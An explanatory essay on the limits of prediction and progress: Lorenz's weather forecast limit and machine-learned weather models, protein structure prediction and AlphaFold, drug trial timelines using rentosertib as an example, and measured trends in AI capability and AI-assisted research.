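The computing needed rises as the gain shrinks. Halving the width of the boxes quadruples the number in each layer and also requires shorter time steps. Lorenz (1975), in *Climatic Predictability*, estimated that doubling the width might make a model ten times faster, so the table assumes that each halving takes ten times as much computing.

| Width of boxes | Computing needed | Range | Gain from the last halving |
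|---|---|---|---|
| 10 km | 1 | 7 days | |
| 5 km | 10 | 10.5 days | 3.5 days |
| 2.5 km | 100 | 12.3 days | 1.75 days |
| 1.25 km | 1,000 | 13.1 days | 21 hours |
| about 10 m | 10 billion | 13.99 days | 10 minutes |

The total depends on how much faster smaller errors grow. In the standard theory of turbulence, eddies half as wide change about 1.6 times as fast, rather than twice as fast, which would make the total about 19 days.

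*A generalization of Lorenz's model for the predictability of flows* reports that critics of Lorenz's model objected mainly to its combination of equations for two-dimensional flow with a pattern of turbulence that doesn't suit large weather systems. Above about 400 kilometres, the real atmosphere has relatively less energy in its smaller motions, and errors spread between scales more slowly. This could extend the forecast limit but doesn't remove it, because at smaller scales the times errors take to spread from one scale to the next still add up to a finite total.

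The equations of fluid motion are deterministic, so a forecast with no error could in principle extend indefinitely. Lorenz claimed that with any error, however small, there is a fixed limit to how far ahead a forecast can reach. When Palmer wrote, nobody had proved that the equations have this property.

### Butterflies and bigger errors

In the popular version of this argument, a butterfly in Brazil causes a tornado in Texas. Roger Pielke Sr and colleagues objected in *Butterfly effects*, published in Physics Today, that friction between molecules would wipe out the effect of anything as small as a butterfly. But Palmer's sum doesn't depend on butterflies, since the errors can start in clouds and gusts.

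Durran and Weyn make a more practical objection in *Thunderstorms Do Not Get Butterflies* (2016). In an updated version of Lorenz's model, knowing nothing about motions 38 metres across ruins predictions of motions 100 kilometres across within about nine hours. But an error of 0.003% in the largest winds does about as much damage, because it quickly creates small-scale errors that then spread back up to larger scales. Nobody can measure the largest winds that accurately, so knowing every small gust would hardly improve the forecast.

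Ordinary improvements still extend the range of today's forecasts. Selz and Craig, in *Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?*, cite an estimate that small-scale errors will become the main problem only when initial errors fall to about 10% of their present size. By the earlier calculation, reducing initial errors that far would add about five days, which would take about half a century at one day per decade.

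A 2019 study by Fuqing Zhang and colleagues estimated that a tenfold reduction in errors in the starting data would extend useful forecasts outside the tropics to about 15 days. In detailed simulations with almost perfect starting data, the limit was about 17 days outside the tropics and more than 20 days within them. The familiar two-week limit is older than Lorenz's 1969 argument. *Exploring the Origin of the Two-Week Predictability Limit* traces it to a 1960s model in which errors doubled every five days.

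### Forecasts without the equations

Since 2022 AI developers have built forecasting models that learn from past weather data instead of solving the equations of physics. A typical one uses a neural network that takes the state of the atmosphere and predicts the state six hours later. Feeding each prediction back in produces a longer forecast. The network learns from a reanalysis, a reconstruction of past global weather that combines old observations with a physics model. The most common reanalysis, ECMWF's ERA5, supplies about 40 years of training data.

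Experts had good reason to doubt that neural networks could learn to forecast the weather from past data. By an earlier estimate, forecasting this way would require about 10³⁰ years of records. That estimate was based on finding a past day when the weather everywhere closely matched today's, then predicting that the same weather would follow. Neural networks need only 40 years of records because they learn how one state of the weather leads to the next, and can apply what they learn from a storm in one region to storms in other regions.

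ECMWF has run a learned model, AIFS, alongside its physics model since February 2025. ECMWF's *2025 forecast evaluation met with positive feedback* (2026) found that AIFS had medium-range errors 5 to 15% lower than the physics model for most variables. If errors double every 1.5 days, a 15% reduction extends the forecast range by about eight hours. The gain is larger late in a forecast, when errors grow more slowly.

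The saving in computing is far larger. ECMWF (2025) reported that an AIFS forecast uses about a thousandth of the energy. The second version of AIFS, which went live in May 2026, added waves and snow cover. ECMWF's *Adapting the AIFS for 50r1* reports that the second version scores worse than the first on some measures, especially in the Arctic.

Google DeepMind's WeatherNext 2 model produces a forecast in under a minute on a single AI chip, while a physics model would need hours on a supercomputer, according to Google's *WeatherNext 2*. The company released the model's code in August 2026, along with a specialised cyclone model. *Google DeepMind open sources WeatherNext 2 and WeatherNext Cyclones* (van Weelie, 2026) reports that the models give forecasters more than a full extra day of warning about a cyclone's path, strength and winds. General forecasts used to take a decade to improve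 that much. The newest version, WeatherNext 3, also learns directly from satellite observations. Gizmodo's *Google DeepMind Just Rolled Out Its Most Accurate AI Global Weather Model* (2026) reports Google's claim that this version makes rain forecasts up to 50% more accurate a day or more ahead.

The small amount of computing needed to run learned models does not include what was used to produce their training data. Producing ERA5 appears to have taken about as much computing as 80,000 high-resolution forecasts with the physics model, based on figures from ECMWF (2026). Most learned models also still need data assimilation to supply their starting state.

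### The errors that don't grow

In 2023 Tobias Selz and George Craig tested whether a machine-learning model, Pangu-Weather, reproduces the growth of very small errors. They ran several forecasts from slightly different starting states, then repeated the test with differences a thousand times smaller. In a physics model, the tiny differences grew very quickly at first, starting in areas of storms and heavy rain, but in Pangu-Weather they did not.

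Selz and Craig repeated the experiment in 2026 with six learned models, including one that combines a neural network with physics equations. None reproduced the effect in a physically consistent way. A few showed rapid growth, but it came from numerical noise, and in some of them it depended on the type of processor used.

Pangu-Weather therefore behaves as if there were no final limit to how far ahead weather can be forecast. Its errors double about once a day, so making the initial errors a thousand times smaller would add about ten days, and doing so again would add ten more. The experiment shows that nobody should rely on such a model to find the real limit. It doesn't show that the models forecast badly today, when initial errors are much larger than the ones in the test. It also can't establish the real limit, because Selz and Craig had to compare the learned models with another model,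 since nobody can rerun the real atmosphere from a slightly different start.

Learned models may even benefit from not simulating clouds and eddies. *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) argues that they learn the average effect of these processes and so avoid the errors that a simulation would create. Pangu-Weather consists of four networks with different time steps, which normally work together. When Hassanzadeh and colleagues ran each one separately, the network with 24-hour steps gave useful forecasts for 9.3 days, and the one with 1-hour steps for only 2.0 days. Small errors also grew much faster in the 1-hour network.

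The 1-hour network has to run 24 times as often, so some of its extra error may simply have accumulated over the additional runs. But a simpler test by Hassanzadeh and colleagues supports the explanation. They trained networks on an artificial system with 8 slow variables and 256 fast ones. A network given all the variables at short intervals reproduced the rapid growth of small errors, but its forecasts of the slow variables were about seven times worse than those of a network given only the slow variables at longer intervals.

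### Thirty days, in hindsight

Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, challenged the two-week limit with GraphCast, an earlier Google DeepMind model. Their method resembles data assimilation, but uses weeks of later weather instead of hours:

1. Run a forecast from the ERA5 record of the atmosphere on a past date.
2. Compare it with what the weather actually did.
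3. Trace the errors back through the network to find small changes to the starting state that would reduce them, and make those changes.
4. Repeat many times, gradually extending the forecast.

They did this for 732 starting times in 2020. The squared error at ten days fell by 86% on average, and every forecast improved. A set of 61 forecasts, fitted over 32 days with more precise arithmetic, remained useful for 27.5 days. The changes to the starting state were no larger than typical errors in such records.

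GraphCast doesn't simulate small scales, yet it followed the real atmosphere for about a month. Vonich and Hakim argued that this would be hard to explain if small-scale errors ruined large-scale forecasts within two weeks. In their view, learned models may lack the butterfly effect because it matters less than physicists thought.

But the method had already used the weather it was supposed to predict, so these were not forecasts in the usual sense. The changes to the starting states might also have compensated for faults in GraphCast. When Vonich and Hakim gave the same starting states to Pangu-Weather, its error after four days fell by only 21%, compared with 62% for GraphCast.

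Vonich and Hakim followed up in November 2026 with *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models*, in which they left the starting state alone and adjusted GraphCast itself to fit each stretch of weather. With about 90,000 adjustable numbers, a quarter of 1% of the network's size, they again reduced the ten-day error by 86%. A good fit is therefore not enough to tell whether the original error came from the starting state or the model.

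They then adjusted both together, but accepted a change to the starting state only if it also improved Pangu-Weather's forecast. With this restriction, the new starting states alone reduced GraphCast's error by 31%, compared with 79% without it. Pangu-Weather's improvement rose from 14% to 21%. So some of the original gain probably came from a more accurate estimate of the atmosphere, but much of it seems to have been specific to GraphCast. Vonich and Hakim now say they are less sure that the 30-day result means the atmosphere is predictable for that long.

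Even if the original interpretation were right, it would not let forecasters see 30 days ahead. In GraphCast, small differences in the starting state double about once a day, so they grow about a billionfold in 30 days. Forecasters would have to choose the right starting state almost that precisely without knowing what happens next. The case for a finite limit still seems stronger, though the limit could be several days beyond two weeks.

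### One future, many possible presents

Chess players can see the whole position, and the difficulty is the number of ways the game could continue. More computing helps by letting a program examine more positions. A weather forecaster has only one future to calculate but doesn't know the exact current state of the atmosphere, and more computing can't recover a wind speed that nobody measured.

A clever search method, like those used to plan delivery routes, can skip most of the possibilities and still find the exact answer. Better forecasting methods help in a different way, by making better use of the available observations or by avoiding errors of their own. Once those gains are exhausted, only better measurements can extend the forecast, and if Lorenz was right, even those eventually stop helping.

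Forecasters can still answer less precise questions. They run about 50 forecasts from slightly different starting states and count how many predict rain. If the forecasts stay close together, the weather is unusually predictable, and if they spread out, people know not to rely on any one of them. Palmer says relief agencies now send food and medicine before a disaster if its probability passes a threshold they chose in advance.

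Averages can also be predicted further ahead than daily weather. Bauer and colleagues put the limit of prediction at one to two weeks for dangerous weather events, about a month for large weather patterns and about a season for unusual conditions in the global circulation. Ocean temperatures change slowly and influence the weather above them, so a forecaster may be able to say that next winter will probably be warmer than usual without knowing whether it will snow on a particular day.

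## Protein structures and new drugs: a prediction solved and a trial that still takes years

A protein is a chain of amino acids, small molecules that come in 20 kinds, and a gene lists them in order. Inside a cell the chain folds into a particular shape, which largely determines what the protein does. Biologists can easily read the complete sequence of amino acids, whereas weather forecasters can't measure the whole atmosphere. But working out one protein's shape in the laboratory can take months or years. The protein folding problem is to predict the shape from the sequence.

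### Too many shapes to try

In 1969 the molecular biologist Cyrus Levinthal pointed out that a protein can't find its shape by trying every possibility. If each amino acid in a chain of 100 could sit in three positions, the chain would have 3¹⁰⁰ possible shapes, or about 5 × 10⁴⁷. Trying them all at 10 trillion a second would take about 10²⁷ years, yet proteins of this length often fold within seconds. Levinthal concluded that they must follow some quicker route.

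*A Firefly-Inspired Method for Protein Structure Prediction in Lattice Models* cites a physical estimate that even a slow-folding chain of n amino acids folds in about e^(n^(2/3)) nanoseconds. That is about two seconds for 100 amino acids and 12 million years for 400, but large proteins usually fold in separate sections.

*An ant colony optimisation algorithm* describes a much simpler model that theorists used to study the problem. Each unit of the chain is either H, which avoids water, or P, which doesn't. The chain lies on a square grid without crossing itself, and scores a point for each pair of H units that sit side by side without being neighbours in the chain. The best fold has the highest score, which corresponds to the lowest energy. BLOPIG's *What is the hydrophobic-polar (HP) model?* gives the chain HPPH as the simplest example. There are 36 ways to lay it on the grid from a given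 starting point, and only the eight U-shaped ones score a point, because they put the two H ends side by side.

Longer chains are much harder. In 1992, Ngo and Marks published an early hardness proof for predicting the shapes of molecules, *Computational Complexity of a Problem in Molecular-Structure Prediction*. Unger and Moult (1993) proved in *Finding the lowest free energy conformation of a protein* that finding the best fold in a grid model is NP-hard. Crescenzi, Goldman and colleagues (1998) proved in *On the Complexity of Protein Folding* that the H and P model is NP-complete even on a flat grid. They did this by translating the problem of finding a round trip that visits every point once into a folding problem. Bonnie Berger and Tom Leighton proved the same result for three dimensions that year.

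Many people took such results as a sign that computers would never predict protein shapes well. According to *Starting at Go*, researchers gradually accepted that physics alone would not give atomic accuracy without an advance as revolutionary as quantum computing. Unger and Moult instead concluded from their proof that a natural protein can't be searching for its lowest-energy shape.

### From random guesses to atomic accuracy

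A year after that proof, John Moult led a group that set up a contest called CASP, which still takes place every two years. Organisers collect proteins whose shapes are not yet public, and teams predict the shapes from the sequences. Assessors then compare the predictions with the experimental results without knowing which team made each prediction.

Since the third contest, the main score has been the GDT-TS. The assessors lay the predicted shape over the real one and find the percentage of amino acids within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms of their correct positions (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre). The score is the average of the four percentages, so 60%, 80%, 90% and 98% give a score of 82. Lupas, Pereira and colleagues (2021) explain in *The breakthrough in protein structure prediction* that a score of about 20 is mostly random, a score of 50 means the overall shape is right, and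 a model that scores above 95 is as accurate as one from an experiment.

| Contest | Best models of the hardest proteins |
|---|---|
| 1994 | essentially random |
| 2016 | about 40 |
| 2018 | over 60 |
| 2020, other teams | below 60 |
| 2020, AlphaFold 2 | usually over 80 |

Progress largely stopped between 2002 and 2016, and some researchers wondered whether anyone would ever solve the problem. DeepMind first entered the competition in 2018 and won, but produced the best model for only about a third of the proteins. In 2020, its second system, AlphaFold 2, had a median score of 92.4 across all the proteins. One assessor remarked that the team was either close to solving the problem or had cheated. Lupas's group then submitted a protein whose structure it had failed to determine for almost ten years, so nobody could have known the answer. The group used AlphaFold 2's prediction to interpret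 its old measurements and soon had the structure.

Jumper, Evans and colleagues (2021), in *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold*, describe how the system works:

1. Search databases for related proteins, mostly from other species, and line up their sequences.
2. Look for positions that tend to change together. If two amino acids touch, a mutation in one often survives only alongside a matching change in the other, so these positions are probably close together in the folded protein.
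3. Keep a table of the relation between every pair of positions, and make the entries consistent. If A is 5 ångströms from B and B is 5 from C, then A and C can be at most 10 apart.
4. Place every amino acid in space to agree with the table, then feed the result back through the network several times to improve it.

Biologists had tried the second step since the 1990s with little success. If amino acid A touches B and B touches C, then A and C may also change together without touching. Around 2010, statistical methods that consider all the pairs at once began to separate direct from indirect links, and neural networks improved on them from 2017. AlphaFold 2's developers designed its network around the geometry of triangles, but the network learned from known structures how to use the evidence. They trained every step together to make the final shape accurate, whereas the networks in earlier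 systems had learned only to predict distances.

AlphaFold 2's typical error in positioning a protein's backbone was 0.96 ångströms, less than the width of a carbon atom (about 1.4 ångströms). The next best method's was 2.8. Training took about 11 days on 128 specialised processor cores, and the finished system can predict the structure of a chain of 384 amino acids in about a minute on one graphics chip. This is a modest amount of computing, but laboratories had spent decades and billions of dollars determining the roughly 100,000 different structures that made the method possible.

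### Why NP-hardness did not prevent this

The hardness proofs cover all possible sequences, but evolved proteins are a small and unusual subset. A cell needs proteins that fold quickly and reliably, so natural selection tends to remove sequences that get stuck while folding. The worst cases seldom arise in evolved proteins, just as they seldom arise in the formulas that chip designers give to SAT solvers.

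AlphaFold also solves a different problem from the one in the proofs. It was trained to predict the structure that an experiment would most likely record, not to search for the shape with the lowest energy, and it doesn't have to be right every time.

AlphaFold relies on the sequences of a protein's evolutionary relatives, and its accuracy falls substantially when fewer than about 30 are known. When Jumper and colleagues removed either of two large sequence databases, the average score fell by less than one point, because each database could mostly replace the other. Removing both lowered it by 6.1 points, and the scores of a few proteins fell by more than 20. A sequence that someone invented to be hard would have no relatives to learn from. If P differs from NP, every fast method must fail to find the best fold for some sequences in the grid models, but biologists rarely need those sequences.

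### What the predictions leave out

Lupas and colleagues considered the basic problem solved for most proteins that have a fixed shape. But many proteins work by moving between several shapes, and AlphaFold usually predicts only one. Devlina Chakravarty, Lauren Porter and colleagues tested it on proteins that can switch between two quite different folds. In 2024 they reported that it had predicted both folds for only one of seven proteins outside its training data, even after producing about 280,000 predicted structures.

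Newer systems are designed to predict the whole range of shapes a protein can take. Microsoft's BioEmu, published in 2025, generates thousands of possible shapes and estimates how common each one is. Its typical error on the energy differences between shapes is about one kilocalorie per mole, which can make its estimate of how common one shape is relative to another wrong by a factor of five. It also models only single chains, while proteins in a cell constantly interact with other molecules.

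Roughly a third of the amino acids in human proteins belong to disordered regions, which have no fixed shape. AlphaFold 2 usually marks these regions as uncertain, which is useful but doesn't show how they behave. AlphaFold 3, which DeepMind and its sister company Isomorphic Labs published in 2024, sometimes wrongly predicts an ordered structure for them.

Predicting the effects of mutations is another weakness. In 2025 Matthew Masters, Amr Mahmoud and Markus Lill tested AlphaFold 3 and three similar systems on a protein that binds ATP, the molecule cells use to carry energy. They replaced all the amino acids that hold ATP in place with the smallest kind, which should have greatly weakened the binding. The systems still put ATP in the same position, and in some tests they did so even when bulky amino acids filled the space. They seem to have memorized where ATP usually goes without learning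 enough of the physics.

### Better tools and fewer drugs

Most drugs work by attaching to a protein and changing what it does. Knowing the protein's shape helps chemists design a molecule that fits, but they can't tell from the shape whether changing that protein will help a patient.

Jack Scannell and colleagues showed in *Diagnosing the Decline in Pharmaceutical R&D Efficiency* (2012) that drug research had become less efficient even as its tools improved. After adjusting for inflation, the number of new drugs approved in the United States per billion dollars of research spending had halved about every nine years since 1950, and by 2010 it was about 80 times lower. They called this Eroom's law, which is Moore's law with "Moore" spelled backwards. Over roughly the same period, the labour needed to work out a protein's structure had fallen about a thousandfold, and DNA sequencing had become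 more than a billion times faster.

Part of their explanation was that new drugs have to improve on a growing list of effective older ones, and that regulators have become more cautious. They also thought companies had overestimated the gains from testing huge numbers of molecules against a chosen protein, because companies often chose the wrong protein.

The decline stopped around 2010. *Breaking Eroom's Law* (2020), by Michael Ringel, Scannell and two colleagues, found that approvals per dollar rose modestly over the following years. They attributed this partly to better evidence about which proteins to target, including from human genetics, and partly to more work on rare diseases. The improvement came before AlphaFold 2.

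### If discovery took no time

In 2010 Steven Paul and colleagues at the drug company Eli Lilly published typical figures for each stage of development:

| Stage | Years | Share of projects that pass |
|---|---|---|
| Finding and improving a molecule | 4.5 | 51% |
| Laboratory and animal safety tests | 1 | 69% |
| Phase 1 (safety, usually in healthy people) | 1.5 | 54% |
| Phase 2 (first tests of benefit in patients) | 2.5 | 34% |
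| Phase 3 (larger trials) | 2.5 | 70% |
| Review by the regulator | 1.5 | 91% |

The stages add up to 13.5 years. If a computer could complete the first stage, discovery, instantly, the total would fall to nine years, making development only 1.5 times as fast. It would also cut the cost per approved drug, including the cost of failures, by about a quarter. Only about 12% of the drugs that enter Phase 1 reach patients, and instant discovery would not change that unless the computer also chose better molecules or better proteins to target.

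### Rentosertib

Rentosertib, for example, is a drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs and typically kills people within two to four years of diagnosis. On 9 September 2026, Insilico Medicine (2026) announced that it had given the drug to the first patient in a Phase 3 trial, which it describes as the first such trial of a drug from generative AI.

The company's software picked the protein TNIK as a target by analysing data on diseased tissue and ageing, along with scientific papers and patents. Other software then designed molecules to block it. *A Scoping Review of Emerging Treatments in the Pipeline* explains that this software started from a known structure of part of TNIK and generated molecules that could bond with one particular amino acid and fill a nearby pocket. According to *A Risk-Tiered Validation Framework for Artificial Intelligence in Drug Discovery*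 (2026), this approach works when the target has one dominant shape, so rentosertib's progress does not show that AI can design drugs for proteins that move a lot.

The timetable combines dates from the earlier trial with the plan that Proffitt (2026), in *Insilico Medicine Launches Phase III Trial for AI-Developed Drug*, reports for the new one:

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| End of 2019 | Target identified |
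| About 18 months later | Candidate molecule chosen |
| June 2023 to August 2024 | Phase 2a trial in China |
| September 2026 | First patient in Phase 3 |
| November 2028 | Last patient enrolled (planned) |
| December 2029 | First results (planned) |
| September 2030 | Approval (hoped for) |

Insilico Medicine says early discovery usually takes 2.5 to 4 years, and *TechBio 3.0 closes the drug discovery loop* (2026) gives a range of 3 to 5. Compared with these figures, the 18 months it took with AI saved between 1 and 3.5 years. *Generative Artificial Intelligence Transitions Pharmaceutical Development* (2026) advises caution about the 18-month figure because it comes from the industry itself.

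The plan takes almost 11 years from target to approval, and would still take more than nine if the 18 months of discovery had taken no time. Insilico's chief executive, Alex Zhavoronkov, told reporters that once a company has a candidate, "you're moving with the speed of traffic." Citeline's *Insilico Fast-Tracks First AI-Designed TNIK Inhibitor For IPF* reported that Insilico went straight to Phase 3 in China without a Phase 2b trial, but about 25 months still passed between the last patient leaving the Phase 2a trial and the first entering Phase 3, which is longer than discovery took.

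### Why Phase 3 needs more patients and a year

The Phase 2a trial gave 71 patients one of three doses or a placebo for 12 weeks. The main measure of benefit was forced vital capacity, the amount of air a person can breathe out after a deep breath. *AI Meets IPF*, a summary by the company, reports that this capacity rose by an average of 98.4 millilitres in the 18 patients on the highest dose and fell by an average of 20.3 millilitres in the 17 on placebo.

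The difference is about 119 millilitres, but with so few patients the margin of error is roughly 125 millilitres either way. That range narrowly includes zero, so the result could be due to chance. Quadrupling the number of patients halves the margin. Phase 3 will enrol 320, and if half of them receive the drug and results vary as much as before, the margin will fall to about 40 millilitres.

Pamrevlumab, another drug for the same disease, shows that a promising Phase 2 result may not be repeated in Phase 3. In a Phase 2 trial with 103 patients, people taking it lost less than half as much lung capacity over 48 weeks as people on placebo. In a Phase 3 trial with 356 patients, reported in 2023, the difference was too small to distinguish from chance, and the drug's maker stopped developing it for this disease.

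Each patient in the rentosertib trial will take the drug or a placebo for 52 weeks, a period that faster computers can't shorten. The main measure will be the yearly rate at which patients lose lung capacity, according to Respiratory Therapy.

### The case for faster trials

Amodei argued in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) that trials are slow largely because most drugs barely work, so doctors need many patients to detect a benefit. A much better drug would need a smaller trial. Pfizer's Covid vaccine trial produced its main Phase 3 result in under four months because the effect was very large and infections were common.

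The number of patients a trial needs falls with the square of the effect. If rentosertib worked twice as well as the trial's planners assumed, a trial of 80 patients would be as conclusive as one of 320. At the planned pace, enrolling 80 patients would take about six and a half months instead of 26, so the results would arrive about 20 months sooner. That is slightly more time than the company would have saved by discovering the drug instantly.

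But a small trial gives less information about safety. If none of 160 people taking a drug has a particular serious side effect, the true rate of that side effect could still be almost 2%. With 40 people, it could be more than 7%. A few patients in the Phase 2a trial had liver problems, so regulators have a reason to want a larger trial.

Better predictions could also mean fewer failures. In 2024 Madura Jayatunga and colleagues at Boston Consulting Group counted trials of drugs that AI had helped discover and found that 21 of 24 had passed Phase 1. If that rate holds, AI is already better than the usual methods at designing molecules that people can tolerate. Only 4 of 10 had passed Phase 2, close to the usual rate, though with ten drugs the true rate could be anywhere from about 12% to 74%.

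With their two rates and Paul's figures for the later stages, the chance of approval rises from 12% to about 22%. More drugs would then reach patients each year, though each would take almost as long as before. Doubling the Phase 2 success rate would cut spending per approved drug by about a third, more than instant discovery would save.

There is good evidence that better knowledge of drug targets can raise success rates. Eric Minikel and colleagues found in 2024 that drugs were 2.6 times as likely to succeed in trials when human genetics already linked the target to the disease. There is much less evidence that AI can supply such knowledge where genetics doesn't, and rentosertib's Phase 3 trial will be one of the first real tests.

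A program that could predict the results of drug trials would help even more, because companies could avoid starting trials that would fail. AlphaFold learned from about 100,000 structures, but US regulators approve only about 50 new drugs a year, and companies often publish little about the drugs that fail. Much of the training data would have to come from trials, which take years to run.

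## Does capability improve smoothly?

Since the 1980s, weather forecasts have come to reach about a day further ahead each decade with the same accuracy. Predictions of protein structures hardly improved between 2002 and 2016, then came close to experimental accuracy within four years. Extending past trends in 2016 would have been roughly accurate for weather forecasts but would have badly underestimated progress on proteins.

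Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, studied how closely progress in five fields had followed computing power. They plotted the performance of past systems for chess, Go, weather forecasting, protein structures and oil exploration against the logarithm of computing power, and fitted a straight line in each field. On such a line, each tenfold increase in computing power corresponds to the same gain in performance.

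### What ten times the computing bought

| Field | Gain from ten times the computing | Yearly growth in computing | Variation the line explains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 242 rating points | 38% | 88% |
| Go | 246 rating points | 95% | 49% |
| Temperature three days ahead | error 0.33°F smaller | 51% | 94% |
| Protein structures | 6.7 points out of 100 | 145% | 87% |
| Oil wells drilled by BP | success rate 43 percentage points higher | 70% | 85% |

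In chess, a player rated 242 points above an opponent scores about 80% on average. The US weather agency's typical error in forecasting temperature three days ahead fell from 5.8°F in 1972 to 3.0°F in 2017. Its computing power grew 51% a year, or more than 100-million-fold over those 45 years, while the error roughly halved.

The last two rows are much weaker evidence than the others. Only five of about 200 papers on protein structures gave enough information to estimate the computing used. For oil, Thompson and colleagues meant to study four companies but found usable data only for BP. They also had to correct for a decline in the success rate of 14 percentage points a year as the easy wells ran out. By their figures, BP's extra computing added only about 10 points a year, so its success rate should have been falling.

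The final column also doesn't separate computing from other things that improved over the same years. If programmers wrote steadily better software while computers got faster, both gains appear in the line as gains from computing. Thompson and colleagues accept that their result includes the effect of the new algorithms needed to use the extra computing. They argue that computing is a cause, because forecasters test this directly by running a model for longer and checking whether the forecast improves. But they also cite a finding that a modern chess program on a 1994 personal computer would have played at Kasparov's level, three years before Deep Blue beat him with special-purpose chips.

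### Why a steady gain needs growing inputs

Suppose a chess lab owns one computer and buys another every year. After nine years it has ten computers, and its program has gained 242 points. The next 242 points require 100 computers, which the lab will have after another 90 years. If the lab doubles its computing every year instead, it gains 242 points every 3.3 years for as long as it can keep doubling.

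The same rule therefore produces either a steady climb or a near standstill, depending on how fast the inputs grow. For decades, falling prices hid the cost of growing inputs. If the price of computing halves every two years, the growth in the chess row costs nothing extra. At the faster growth rate for Go, the bill rises about 25-fold in a decade. If prices stopped falling, the Go bill would rise about 800-fold. Thompson and colleagues expect progress in many fields to slow for this reason as chips become harder to improve.

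Better methods can change how accuracy depends on computing. According to the fitted line, a weather forecast that uses a thousandth of the computing should have an error about 1°F larger. The machine-learning models that forecasters have adopted since 2025 use roughly a thousandth of the energy of a physics model and are usually more accurate, though this energy comparison excludes the computing used to produce their training data.

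### The trend in AI

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines the results of many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The scale is arbitrary, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) at 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) at 150. The table shows how the best score has risen.

| Date | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | 126 |
| June 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 130 |
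| December 2024 | o1 | 143 |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | 150 |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5 Pro | 162 |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 174 |

The last figure also appears on the website Globaia, which plots Epoch's data. Epoch found that the best score had risen in a nearly straight line, by 14 points a year, since September 2024. At that rate it would reach about 167 in November 2026, so the new record came roughly half a year early.

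The trend had already changed once. In September 2024 OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Developers train them largely by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model's successful attempts at a problem. Models without this training improved by only 6 points a year. A forecaster extending that rate from April 2024 would have expected a score of about 143 in November 2026, and 174 only around the start of 2032.

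Epoch AI had earlier estimated that progress sped up by 90% in April 2024. When it compared four measures of capability, it found that three had sped up, and that two straight lines with a one-off jump between them fitted the data best. Capability has therefore improved smoothly over periods of a year or two, but less smoothly over four years.

The evaluation group METR uses a different measure, the time horizon, which is the length of task, in hours of a skilled person's work, that a model completes half the time. Globaia gives a doubling time of four months. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10%, but the horizons themselves could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. At four months per doubling, an error of that size would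 shift a forecast by about five months. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure.

The inputs behind these trends are growing faster than most of those in Thompson's study. Anthropic's spending on computing is rising fourfold each year, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimates that better algorithms halved the computing needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. If a developer's computing grew fourfold each year and its algorithms improved at that pace, the combined effect would be like having 11 times as much computing each year.

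Five more years of fourfold growth would multiply Anthropic's spending by about a thousand. Epoch AI says its report, commissioned by Google DeepMind, found that developers could probably overcome possible shortages of computing, power and data up to 2030. Even so, spending can't keep quadrupling for long. Unless computing gets much cheaper or algorithms improve faster, the capability trend should eventually slow.

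### Faster progress at Anthropic

Algorithms may already be improving faster, because AI models now do some of the research. METR staff spent eleven weeks examining this at Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that the company's models are improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's central estimate is a 1.9-fold speed-up, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. It also reports METR's guess that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

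Including models from every developer reduces the estimate to 1.4. The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist gives one possible reason in a November post to *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024). OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, but Anthropic's didn't double until late 2025. If each company sped up only once, Anthropic may have benefited later from the same kind of training.

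Another possibility is that capability jumped once, at Anthropic's Mythos model, and improved at the same rate before and after. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, says the public models alone could support this reading, but he thinks the unreleased models in METR's data rule it out. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, drew new lines through the same data and found that a jump at Mythos fits well if the later slope is also 1.63 times the earlier one.

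METR had evidence that these bloggers could not see, because Anthropic removed from the published report most of what METR found most informative. The case that progress at Anthropic sped up seems good, but the public evidence that AI caused most of the speedup is weaker, because reasoning training could have produced a similar curve.

### Predicting the next word

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, thinks developers should track how well a model predicts text, a simpler measure than test scores. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) records how well the company's models do this after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge collection of text.

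Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the measure with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The model sees the first three words and gives a probability for each possible next word. If it gives "chocolate" a probability of 25%, its loss on that word is −ln(0.25), or about 1.39. At 50%, the loss is 0.69. Averaging over every word in a text gives the pretraining loss, also called log-perplexity. (Models actually predict tokens, which can be shorter than words.)

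OpenAI measured 13 models on its own code, which it had kept out of their training. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) found that the models' loss on this code fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast. If a model typically gave the right token a probability of 50%, a model from a year later would typically give it 51% at the old rate and 58% at the new one.

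This record has a very different shape from the capabilities index. Mowshowitz notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) that pretraining loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. Over the same period, the index rose from 126 to 153. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, compares GPT-4o with the reasoning model o3. The two had roughly the same pretraining loss, but GPT-4o scored 127 on the index and o3 scored 149, a gap due largely to reinforcement learning.

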